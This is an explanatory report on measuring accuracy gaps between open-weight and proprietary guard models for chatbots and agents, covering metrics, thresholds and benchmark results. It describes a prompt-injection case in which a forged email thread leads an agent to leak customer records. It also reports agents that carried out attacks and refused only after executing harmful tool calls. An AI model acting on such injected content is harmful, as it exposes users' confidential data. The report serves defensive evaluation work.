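# Open-weight and proprietary guard models: measuring the accuracy gap and deciding what to deploy

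## What guard models are and which kinds are compared

A guard model is a machine-learning model that another system uses to classify content or actions as safe or harmful. That system may be a chatbot, which only produces text, or an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox, run a command or move money. The guard usually takes no part in the task. It receives a message or a proposed action and returns a classification, and ordinary software then allows the item, blocks it or passes it to a person.

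Some guards are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Others are proprietary models, available only through the developer's service or a cloud provider's. A team that wants to run its guard in-house needs to know how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by doing so. Published answers differ a good deal, partly because the word "guard" covers several different products and partly because people often quote figures that instead measure how readily a model itself refuses to do harm.

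### Where a guard sits

An employee might ask an agent with access to the company's customer database and email to deal with the morning's messages. If one of them is a forged thread in which the employee appears to have agreed to send a customer list to an outside consultant, the agent may attach the list to a new message and prepare to send it. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar attack in its test suite for agents, in which a fabricated email thread implies the user's approval, the agent infers consent, and confidential sales records go to the attacker.

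A guard placed before the main model receives the employee's request. In Qwen's published example, Qwen3Guard, an open-weight guard from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives a question about making a bomb the label "unsafe" and the category "violent". A request to deal with the morning's messages is harmless, so the guard should label it safe. Operators can also have the guard check the material that the agent reads while working, which would include the forged thread. But the thread looks like ordinary office correspondence, and operators would soon switch off a guard that flagged every email agreeing to share a file.

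A guard placed after the main model receives both the request and the response. Qwen3Guard then adds a third line to its output, recording whether the response was a refusal. If the main model politely refuses the bomb question, the output is "safe, no category, refusal yes". One variant, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels each token (a word or fragment of a word) as the main model produces it, so the software can cut off a harmful answer partway through. Checking responses works well enough for text, but in the email example the response is a harmless sentence such as "I have sent the list to the consultant", which the guard receives only after the file has been sent.

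The last place for a guard is between the agent's proposed action and its execution. Here the guard receives the tool call, which consists of the name of the email function, the recipient's address, the message and the attachment. It may also receive the trajectory, the record of the request, the agent's steps so far and their results. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a guard that intercepts every tool call and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block, or escalate to a human. For the customer list, escalation is probably right, because one question to the employee would expose the forgery.

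Yang argues that a list of forbidden patterns, though cheaper and easier to audit than a model, reliably catches only dangerous actions with a fixed signature, such as a command that deletes an entire file system. Rules fail when safe and harmful actions look the same, as when an engineer fixing a fault and a thief use the same command to fetch a stored password. Adding rules written for cloud systems raised overall accuracy on held-out examples from 48% to 56%, but accuracy did not change in the categories that depend on intent. Four language models acting as judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. The exact figures deserve some caution because the paper is a single-author preprint and its examples are a curated collection, not live traffic. The underlying argument is sound, though, and it also applies to guard models. If two tool calls are identical, a model that receives only the call can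 do little better than a rule. To tell the real consultant from the impostor, it needs the trajectory, or a fact about the address that the company knows and the guard may not.

### Four kinds of guard

The guard models in published comparisons differ in whether their weights are available and whether their developers trained them specifically to classify safety.

| | Downloadable weights | Available only as a service |
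|---|---|---|
| Trained for safety classification | Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma | OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Azure AI Content Safety |
| General-purpose, instructed to classify | gpt-oss-120b, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT, Claude and Gemini models |

Specialised open-weight guards tend to be small. Meta's original Llama Guard is a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that labels prompts and responses against a list of harms. Qwen3Guard comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen trained it on 1.19 million prompts and responses labelled for safety. IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma belong to the same group. Models of this size are small enough for an operator to run on every message. But a guard trained on prompts and responses has had few examples of tool calls, such as a call to an email function with its arguments.

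A prompted guard is a general-purpose model instructed to act as a guard. The developer writes a prompt that defines what counts as harmful, includes the item to be judged and asks for a verdict in a set format. Any capable open-weight model can be used this way, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which some comparisons test as a guard on tool calls. Such models are far larger and slower than the specialised guards, but they have general knowledge of what commands do and how fraud works. Prompted proprietary models, which include the most capable models on the market, work the same way, except that the developer sends each item to the provider.

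Proprietary moderation services are the hosted counterpart of the specialised guards. A customer sends content and receives category labels or scores, while the provider keeps the weights. Alibaba Cloud sells a guardrails service that runs on Qwen3Guard technology, so nearly the same guard can be tested as an open-weight model or a proprietary one, depending on whether the tester downloaded it or paid for the service.

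These distinctions affect how to interpret a report that proprietary guards beat open-weight ones. If the test compared an 8-billion-parameter specialised guard with a leading proprietary general model, the difference in score would combine the effects of size, general ability and safety training, and the availability of the weights may have contributed nothing. A developer who concluded that self-hosting reduces accuracy would have overlooked the option of hosting a large general model and prompting it. Conversely, a large prompted open-weight model may well outscore a cheap moderation service, but that would be weak evidence of how it compares with the best proprietary model given the same prompt.

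### Fixed categories and policies supplied at run time

Every guard applies a policy, the written rules that define what counts as harmful. In guards with fixed categories, the developer sets the policy during training, so the operator can use the guard immediately without writing one. Qwen3Guard, for example, has nine categories for prompts, including violence, personal information, copyright violation and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training).

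Organisations differ on what they consider unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which the operator can count as either safe or unsafe. Qwen argues that guards with only two labels struggle to suit test datasets of differing strictness. The extra label gives the operator a choice between a strict and a loose setting, but it does not let the operator add a rule.

The company in the example might have a rule that customer records may go to an outside address only if the employee has confirmed the recipient that day. None of the nine categories matches this rule. Personal information is the closest, but the company's staff routinely and legitimately send personal information to customers and suppliers. With a run-time policy, the operator supplies the rule as text alongside each item, and the guard judges the tool call against it. All prompted guards work this way, as do a few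 specialised ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral. Shieldstral is a small classifier that screens text and images against plain-language rules, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The flexibility means that somebody has to write the policy, and a vague one will produce erratic verdicts from even a very good model. It also makes guards harder to compare. When testers score a fixed-category guard against labels that follow some other policy, the guard can score lower even though it applies its own categories correctly. A prompted guard that received the testers' full policy has an advantage unrelated to its weights.

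### Guard accuracy and an agent's own refusals

To measure a guard, testers give it items that people have already labelled safe or harmful, then count the harmful items it misses and the safe ones it flags. Many of the figures that circulate about open-weight and proprietary models come from a different test, in which the model acts as an agent and testers record whether it does something harmful. A model that does well on one test may do badly on the other. It might correctly identify a theft when asked about it, yet help with one in the middle of a long task. An agent that refuses anything involving a password will look safe in a test of behaviour, but it would be a very poor guard because it would flag too many safe items.

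In DTap, Chen and colleagues test how agents behave in simulated copies of services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal, across 14 domains. A program then checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. In a direct attack, the user is the attacker. In an indirect attack, a third party plants material for the agent to find, such as the forged thread. An agent built on gpt-oss-120b carried out 46.5% of the direct attacks. On file-system tasks alone its rate was 70.0%, lower than those of the proprietary models GPT-5.4 (84.0%) and GPT-5.2 (83.6%). Chen and colleagues observe that gpt-oss-120b went along with most attacks but often lacked the ability to finish them. It also completed only 36.2% of the harmless tasks, so the attacks it failed to carry out are not evidence of good judgement.

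Two other results from the same paper show that this kind of rate is far from a measure of a model's judgement. GPT-5.2 carried out 58.8% of direct attacks when it ran in OpenAI's agent software and 38.6% when it ran in OpenClaw, an alternative framework. The model was the same, so the 20-point difference came from the software around it. Chen and colleagues also found that agents in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks frequently executed a harmful tool call first and refused afterwards. This counts as a failure, but the refusal suggests that the model could recognise the harm, and it might have given the right verdict if asked before execution.

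*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two abilities. It cuts off recorded agent tasks at the point where something could go wrong and has each of 20 models write the next thought and action. When there was no safe way to fulfil the request, the models it classes as frontier acted unsafely on 26.8% to 40.0% of items, compared with 57.9% to 82.6% for the general open-weight models. This is not exactly a split between proprietary and open models, because the frontier group includes GLM-5.1, which has open weights. Models whose written thoughts identified the risk generally acted more safely, but about half of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's actions were unsafe even when it spelled out the likely consequences. In one case much like the customer list, models that had at first held back from sharing customers' personal data outside the company went ahead once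 the user had authorised it in advance and become unreachable.

AURA-Eval does include one small test of judging, which checks its own scoring method. On 84 actions, the most common verdict of a panel of five language models agreed with human annotators 78.6% of the time. But the judges had a written explanation of the risk in each scenario, which a guard in real use would not have. The test also does not show how the 20 tested models would compare as guards.

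The third result that people cite concerns GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. The Next Web reports that it refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular put GLM-5.2's successor through 13 offensive cyber scenarios and also recorded no refusals. These findings about what the models will do for an attacker are serious, but a model that knows enough to carry out an intrusion may also know enough to recognise one, and neither SaferAI nor Irregular set out to test that.

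When a hosted model refuses a request, the refusal may not come from the model itself. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of cyber tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses, provider content filters and switches to a fallback model accounted for 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals (99.5%) recorded for closed models. A comparison in which a proprietary model seems more cautious than an open-weight one may therefore be comparing a model that has a guard with a model that has none.

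This is also the main reason a developer may need a self-hosted guard. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that monitoring, classifiers and user bans depend on controlling access to a model, so developers cannot apply them universally once the weights are public. Whoever runs an open-weight agent therefore has to supply the screening. A hosted guard could do it, but a guard that checks actions needs the trajectory, which in the example contains the customer list, so the company would be sending an outside party the file it wants to keep in. Providers can also change or withdraw a hosted model, while downloaded weights stay the same. Cost and delay matter too, because the guard runs at every step. If a developer's data may not leave the building, a proprietary guard is not really an option, and the accuracy gap mainly helps the developer judge how much other protection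 the agent needs.

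## How an accuracy gap is defined and computed

To compare two guards, a tester runs both on the same labelled items. If the guards return yes-or-no verdicts, each guard's result on an item is one of four outcomes: it flags a harmful item (true positive, TP), misses a harmful item (false negative, FN), flags a safe item (false positive, FP, or false alarm), or allows a safe item (true negative, TN). The common measures of accuracy are all calculated from the counts of these outcomes, and they can rank the two guards differently.

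Suppose guard A flags 90% of harmful items and 5% of safe ones, while guard B flags 80% of harmful items and 1% of safe ones. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe items, A has 900 true positives, 100 misses, 50 false alarms and 950 safe items allowed. B has 800 true positives, 200 misses, 10 false alarms and 990 safe items allowed.

### Measures built from the four counts

| Measure | Formula | Question | Guard A | Guard B |
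|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of the harmful items does the guard catch? | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | What share of the safe items does it flag? | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of its flags are correct? | 0.947 | 0.988 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Does it have both high recall and high precision on this test set? | 0.923 | 0.884 |
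| Macro-F1 | (F1 for harmful items + F1 for safe items) / 2 | Does it identify both classes well, if each counts equally? | 0.925 | 0.894 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2 | What is its average success rate over the two classes? | 0.925 | 0.895 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A guard with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.18. The formula does not include true negatives (TN), the safe items a guard allows. Macro-F1 includes them by averaging this F1 with a second one that treats "safe" as the positive class, 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN).

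Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with the guard developer NVIDIA, calculates F1 separately on three datasets and averages the results with equal weight. Some headline scores also include things other than accuracy. *CircleGuardBench*, from a company that sells guards, multiplies several F1 scores together and adjusts the product for errors and running time. A flawless guard that exceeds the time limit scores 0.7, so a gap between two guards on this benchmark could be mostly a difference in speed.

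Guard A scores higher than guard B on F1, macro-F1 and balanced accuracy. If A were proprietary and B open-weight, a leaderboard would show the proprietary guard about four points ahead on F1.

### What happens when harm is rare

Half the items in that test set are harmful, a far higher share than any operator would expect among an agent's actions. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Guard A catches 90 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, so its precision is 1.8%. Guard B catches 80 and raises 999 false alarms, so its precision is 7.4%. B now has the higher F1, 0.14 compared with 0.03 for A, even though neither guard has changed.

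The cause is the base rate, the share of items that are harmful. If the base rate is π, precision equals

π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

As π shrinks, the false alarms swamp the catches. The table applies the formula to both guards.

| Base rate | Precision, A | Precision, B | F1, A | F1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 98.8% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 7% | 57.5% | 85.8% | 0.70 | 0.83 |
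| 1% | 15.4% | 44.7% | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 7.4% | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The two guards tie on F1 when about 24% of items are harmful. In Artificial Analysis's comparison, roughly 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, are toxic, while 200 of the 450 prompts (44%) in XSTest, a hand-written set, are unsafe. A would have a lower F1 than B on a set with ToxicChat's mix and a higher F1 on a set with XSTest's. F1 reliably indicates correct safety judgements only if the test set has about the same share of harmful items as the traffic the guard will screen, although *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guards, treats it as a reliable indicator.

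Lowering the false-alarm rate can offset the effect of a low base rate on precision. In an example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. When only 0.1% are attacks, its false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.1% to keep precision almost the same, at 47.4%. Because operators seldom know their base rate exactly, the paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the interactions checked. For an agent, that might mean screening outgoing emails and payments but not every file it opens.

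Recall and the false-alarm rate depend on what kinds of items are in the test, though not on how many are harmful. Overall recall, for example, is an average over types of harm, weighted by how often each type occurs in the test. In a related analysis of models' refusals, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies each category's failure rate by the category's frequency in real conversations, and finds that even rough frequencies can change the interpretation of the results.

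Balanced accuracy also stays the same at every base rate, which is a drawback here because it gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. In the 100,000 actions, a point of recall is one more harmful action caught, while a point of false alarms is 999 interruptions. So A still has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.925 to 0.895, even though many operators would prefer B in this setting.

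Whether they should prefer B depends on how much harm the missed actions would do and how long false alarms take to check. A catches ten more harmful actions than B but raises 3,996 more false alarms, about 400 for each extra catch. If an employee needs two minutes to check an alarm, each extra catch takes about 13 hours of checking. That may be worth it to stop a customer list from leaving the company, but hardly to stop a rude email.

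### Strictness and skill

Many guards calculate a score and flag an item when the score exceeds a threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the guard catches more harmful items but also raises more false alarms. A and B could be the same model at two thresholds, in which case the four-point gap in F1 would not measure how well either guard tells harmful items from safe ones.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) ranked 14 guards by recall. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard came first, with a recall of 84.0% when its "controversial" label was counted as unsafe. With the label counted as safe, its recall was 46.8%, and it would have come tenth. The paper's figures imply that counting the label as safe also lowers the guard's false-alarm rate, from about 46% to 7%.

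Those implied rates also allow a fairer comparison with the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, which came second to last with a recall of 24.9%. Its false-alarm rate works out at about 7%, nearly the same as Qwen3Guard's at the loose setting. On this dataset, Qwen3Guard's recall is 59 points higher at the stricter setting used for the ranking, but only 22 points higher at the loose setting. More than half of its lead in the ranking therefore came from the stricter setting.

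One way to take the threshold out of the comparison is to look at all thresholds at once. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from its strictest setting to its loosest. The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well the scores rank the items. If a tester draws one harmful and one safe item at random, AUC is the probability that the harmful one scores higher, with ties counting half. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) gives the formula as

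AUC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of the harmful item and S⁻ that of the safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

One weakness of AUC for guards is that it averages over all false-alarm rates, including rates that no operator would accept. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals. On one family of attacks against Llama-3, a detector had an AUC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. This happened because the attacks scored higher than most safe prompts but lower than the top few per cent, where the threshold lay. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a monitor for agents had an AUC of 0.957 but a recall of 0.64 with a 5% limit on false alarms.

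The second weakness appears when a guard returns only labels. If "harmful" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0, the harmful item outscores the safe one with probability recall × (1 − false-alarm rate), and many of the other pairs are ties. For guard A, that probability is 0.855. Adding half of the 0.14 probability of a tie gives 0.925, which equals A's balanced accuracy. This equality holds for any guard with only two possible scores. The figures that Harsh and colleagues list as ROC-AUC also match balanced accuracy, so they still depend on each guard's strictness.

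A comparison can also be unfair if one model provides scores and the other only labels. *Trust The Typical* (2026) used probabilities from the hosted OpenAI and Perspective moderation services but mapped Llama Guard's verdicts to fixed values. This puts Llama Guard, the open-weight model, at a disadvantage on AUC. The disadvantage is avoidable, because anyone running Llama Guard can read the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe".

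### Matching the false-alarm rate

A better comparison for most purposes is recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, which shows how much harm each guard catches when both interrupt safe work equally often. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) say in *Reasoning's Razor* that deployed classifiers often need a false-alarm rate below 1%.

The tester chooses a false-alarm budget α, such as 0.01, and runs each guard on a sample of safe items. Each guard's threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of its scores, the value that only a share α of the safe items exceed. With 1,000 safe items and a 1% budget, the ten highest-scoring items are above the threshold. The tester then applies each guard's threshold to new items and records the recall and the actual false-alarm rate. The tester also needs a rule for ties, because a threshold cannot flag only some of the items that share a score. *Prompt-Induced Score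 Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) keeps tied items together and picks the threshold with the highest recall among those that stay within the budget.

B flags 1% of safe items and has a recall of 0.80. The tester raises A's threshold until A also flags 1% of safe items. A is the better guard at that false positive rate if it still catches 85% of the harmful items, but the worse one if it catches 70%. The original figures are consistent with either result. The order could also change at a 5% false positive rate, because two ROC curves can cross.

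Chegini and colleagues found such a reversal when they compared classifiers that reason in writing before giving a verdict with the same models answering directly. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, a safety classifier built on Llama-3-8B had a recall of 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without it. Reasoning pushed the model's scores towards 0 or 1 even when it was wrong, so no threshold could separate its mistakes from its correct flags. The models in this study were open-weight, so the result may not carry over to proprietary ones. It is still a reason for caution when an accuracy table compares a proprietary model that reasons first with a small open-weight guard that answers directly.

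Small errors in matching false-alarm rates can change recall substantially. For one detector in the study by Tehabsim and colleagues, recall on a family of attacks went from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A threshold's false-alarm rate may also change on new material. When Tehabsim and colleagues set that detector's threshold for 5% false alarms on curated instructions, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold raised no alarms on 192 safe replies from each of two models. After the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 15 of 192 safe replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

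The safe items used for matching should therefore come from the operator's own traffic or very similar traffic. Statistical guarantees also depend on similar data. The method in *ConformalGuard* (2026), tested on phishing emails, controls how often a classifier flags legitimate messages, as long as new messages resemble those used to set the threshold, but it does not guarantee any level of recall.

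### When a proprietary model returns only a label

Matching requires a score from at least one of the two guards. The tester can always get one from an open-weight guard, for example from the probabilities it assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe" when it gives its verdict. Many proprietary models return only the verdict. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) reports that seven of its nine models, and most commercial services, do not expose these probabilities.

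The simplest solution is to leave the proprietary model as it is and adjust the open-weight model's threshold until their false-alarm rates match. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) uses this approach to compare harm detectors with language models' own refusals, which also give only a yes or a no. For each of 15 models, the paper sets the detector's threshold so that it flags as many safe prompts as the model refused, then compares recall. The refusals caught 32% of the harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, and Llama Guard 3 caught 40% at the matched rate (all medians over the models). If B were a proprietary guard that returned only labels, the tester would tighten A's threshold until its false-alarm rate was 1%, then compare its recall with B's 0.80.

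This compares the guards at only one false-alarm rate, that of the proprietary model. If that model flags 15% of safe actions, the result is of little use to an operator who can tolerate 1%. The tester can try to get a second rate by changing the prompt, for instance by telling the model to flag an item only when it is at least 90% certain. But this instruction may also change how well the model separates harmful items from safe ones, so each prompt is best treated as a separate guard. When Chegini and colleagues gave the instruction to QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, recall on ToxicChat at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 21.5% to 40.1%.

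Another option is to prompt the model to state its confidence. The tester then converts the answer into a probability of harm, so an answer of "safe" with 95% confidence becomes 5%. The resulting scores are coarse. Across 25 pairings of models and datasets, Sun and colleagues found between 1 and 13 distinct confidence levels, with a median of six. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six pairings they tried. Their tasks were question answering and textual inference, but the problem also occurs in safety classification. For QwQ-32B without reasoning, stated confidence gave an average recall of 10.0% at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 30.6% for token probabilities, and its recall was zero on several datasets.

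Querying the model repeatedly gives finer scores but costs more. The tester can sample the verdict several times and use the share of "harmful" answers as the score, which *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) includes as a baseline. Ten samples allow eleven possible scores. Sun and colleagues asked the model ten different sub-questions and trained a small model to combine the answers, which raised the median number of distinct scores from 6 to 228. Their method required ten times as many calls and sometimes ranked items worse than a strong model's single stated confidence did. For most testers, matching the open-weight model to the proprietary model's false-alarm rate is cheaper and easier to defend.

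### Whether recall should come first

Harsh and colleagues argue that recall should be the primary measure, because missing harmful content is a greater risk than flagging safe content. They are particularly worried about guards that look good on precision, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which is right 81% of the time when it flags something but misses three quarters of the unsafe items. They argue that no level of precision makes up for missing that many. They defend counting "controversial" as unsafe for the same reason. Doing so raised recall by 37 points and F1 by 14, but lowered precision by 20.

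An operator who chose a guard on precision alone could end up with one that rarely flags anything. Recall alone has the opposite flaw, since a guard that flags everything has a recall of 100% and would have come first in the paper's ranking. Ranking by F1 would still have placed that guard above eight of the 14 tested, because 54.7% of the test items are unsafe and flagging everything therefore gives an F1 of 0.71. The 14-point improvement in F1 from the stricter setting also depends on this mix of safe and unsafe items. If Qwen3Guard's implied false-alarm rates held in a stream where 0.1% of items were harmful, the stricter setting would have the lower F1.

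Artificial Analysis instead reports recall next to specificity (the share of safe items allowed) and lets the operator choose which to favour. It recommends favouring recall for clinical tools and child safety, and specificity for consumer chat and creative tools, where occasional misses do less damage than constant refusals. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) likewise treats the harm a guard lets through and the legitimate content it rejects as separate problems, and counts delay as part of the second.

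The reply is stronger for an agent than for a chatbot. At a false-alarm rate of 46%, the guard would stop nearly half of all safe actions. The company would turn it off, or staff would approve flagged actions without reading them, and its recall in practice would be close to zero. Harsh and colleagues are right that a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, but how much more varies between deployments, and ranking guards by recall gives no weight to false alarms. Comparing recall at a stated false-alarm rate still prioritizes catching harm, but it doesn't reward a guard for flagging everything. The operator decides how many interruptions the work can tolerate, then chooses the guard that catches the most harm within that limit.

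## Comparing guards on prompts and responses

Researchers have tested guards on text far more often than on agent actions. On text, proprietary guards' lead is often small and sometimes absent. It is widest when a small specialised guard has to apply a long policy whose rules depend on one another. Few published comparisons test guards at the same false-alarm rate. Most report F1 scores or exact agreement with a label, so a difference of a point or two means little.

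### OpenAI's test of policies supplied at run time

A conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier never receives the policy itself and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier. gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters, instead takes the policy at run time and reasons in writing about how the rules apply before it gives a verdict. An operator who disagrees with a verdict can read the reasoning, find the policy wording that led to it and edit that wording.

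OpenAI first developed this method for Safety Reasoner, a model that screens the outputs of OpenAI's products. It trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. Safety Reasoner is in effect a proprietary specialised guard, but OpenAI uses it only internally.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these guards on multi-policy accuracy. The model receives a text and several policies at once and decides for each policy whether the text violates it. The answer counts as correct only if every verdict matches the reference label. For example, a post that insults a colleague and gives her home address might violate a harassment policy and a privacy policy but not a violence policy. A model that flagged all three would be marked incorrect for that post.

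Scores on this measure are therefore low even for good guards. If a model were right 86% of the time on each policy and its errors were independent, it would get five policies right together only 47% of the time. (OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so five is just an illustration.)

| Model | Access | Multi-policy accuracy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
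| Safety Reasoner | Internal to OpenAI | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Open weights | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Open weights | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Proprietary | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open weights | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open weights | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The larger open guard beat gpt-5-thinking, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, by 3.1 points. Safety training made the difference, since gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI built the guard from, scored 10.7 points below gpt-5-thinking. But Safety Reasoner, a proprietary model with the same kind of training, scored highest. It led the larger open guard by 5.9 points, which is probably the fairest comparison in the table because both models are safety specialists.

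OpenAI wrote the policies, labelled the texts and trained the guards, so the guards' training data was probably very similar to the test material. OpenAI also gives no sample size or margin of error for this test, so the 0.4-point lead of the 20-billion-parameter guard over gpt-5-thinking is best treated as a tie.

Differences are smaller on the two public test sets. OpenAI released the 2022 moderation set, a collection of labelled texts, with a research paper. The ToxicChat messages come from a public demonstration of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, and have human labels for toxicity and jailbreaking. Both open guards scored 3.1 points higher than gpt-5-thinking on the moderation set, but 1.1 and 1.7 points lower on ToxicChat. OpenAI gave the models its full internal policies for the moderation set and a short handwritten prompt for ToxicChat. A guard trained to follow detailed policies may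 benefit less from a short prompt, though with only two datasets this is a guess.

OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) gives some support for this. Its open guard, with only 0.8 billion parameters, has an F1 of 83.5% on ToxicChat, higher than any model in OpenAI's table. The guard's developers reported that score themselves and used a different set-up, so the exact margin means little. Still, it would be hard to argue from ToxicChat that self-hosting reduces accuracy.

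### Long policies and newer proprietary models

gpt-5-thinking is no longer a good stand-in for the best proprietary models, and papers from 2026 vary widely in what they use instead. *ConsisGuard* (2026) has GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 among its comparison models, while *UniGuard* (2026) and *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) use GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A table that includes "proprietary models" may thus be about models two generations old.

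*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 alongside large open-weight models and specialised guards. The test has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model has to list every rule the conversation violates.

The easiest policies have about 16 rules, which the model can check one by one. The intermediate policies have about 29, including exceptions and extra conditions. For example, one rule might forbid sending customer records outside the company, while another permits it for auditors who have signed an agreement. The hardest policies have about 33 rules rewritten in invented terms, so that a model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety.

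The score, called the rule matching rate, is the average of four versions that differ in how many errors they allow. If a conversation violates ten rules, the strictest version allows no missed rules and no wrongly added ones. The other three allow up to one, two and three of each.

| Model | Access | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions | Invented terms | Average | Cases refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
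| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 70.7% | 56.8% | 32.9% | 54.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Proprietary | 73.8% | 51.1% | 31.0% | 52.9% | 5.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Open weights | 68.3% | 54.1% | 33.1% | 52.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open weights | 70.8% | 54.5% | 30.6% | 52.2% | 6.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Open weights | 56.8% | 12.1% | 2.1% | 23.6% | 0.5% |

The accuracy gap here is 31 points if gpt-oss-safeguard-120b represents the open-weight models, but only 2 points if Kimi-K2.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro does. Whether a model's weights are open does not explain the spread among the other models. The proprietary Grok-4.3 averaged 40.6%, and the open-weight GLM-5.1 averaged 42.7%.

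Even the two-point lead is doubtful. When a guard refuses to process a conversation, it returns no verdict, and Zhang and colleagues leave that case out of the scores. Counting these refusals as failures would give roughly 50.5% for Kimi-K2.6, 50.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 49.9% for GPT-5.5. The labels may also favour proprietary models. Four of them (Grok-4.1, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) wrote the conversations and policies, and three of the four voted on each label. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels in the sample they reviewed, but any remaining systematic errors could help later models from the same companies.

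gpt-oss-safeguard's low score does not mean that it misunderstands rules. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which the model judges one rule at a time, along with whatever context applies to that rule. The 120-billion-parameter guard's average rose from 23.6% to 52.4%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 54.2% to 55.5%. On independent rules the guard was slightly ahead, at 65.3% to 64.5%. So it could apply a single rule about as well as GPT-5.5, but it could not keep track of thirty at once.

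This suggests that an operator with a long policy could split it into separate questions. Doing so requires 16 to 33 calls for each conversation, and someone has to work out beforehand which exceptions belong with which rules. How well it works also depends on the guard. In the same one-rule-at-a-time test, three other open guards that accept custom policies averaged 27.6%, 6.5% and 0.6%.

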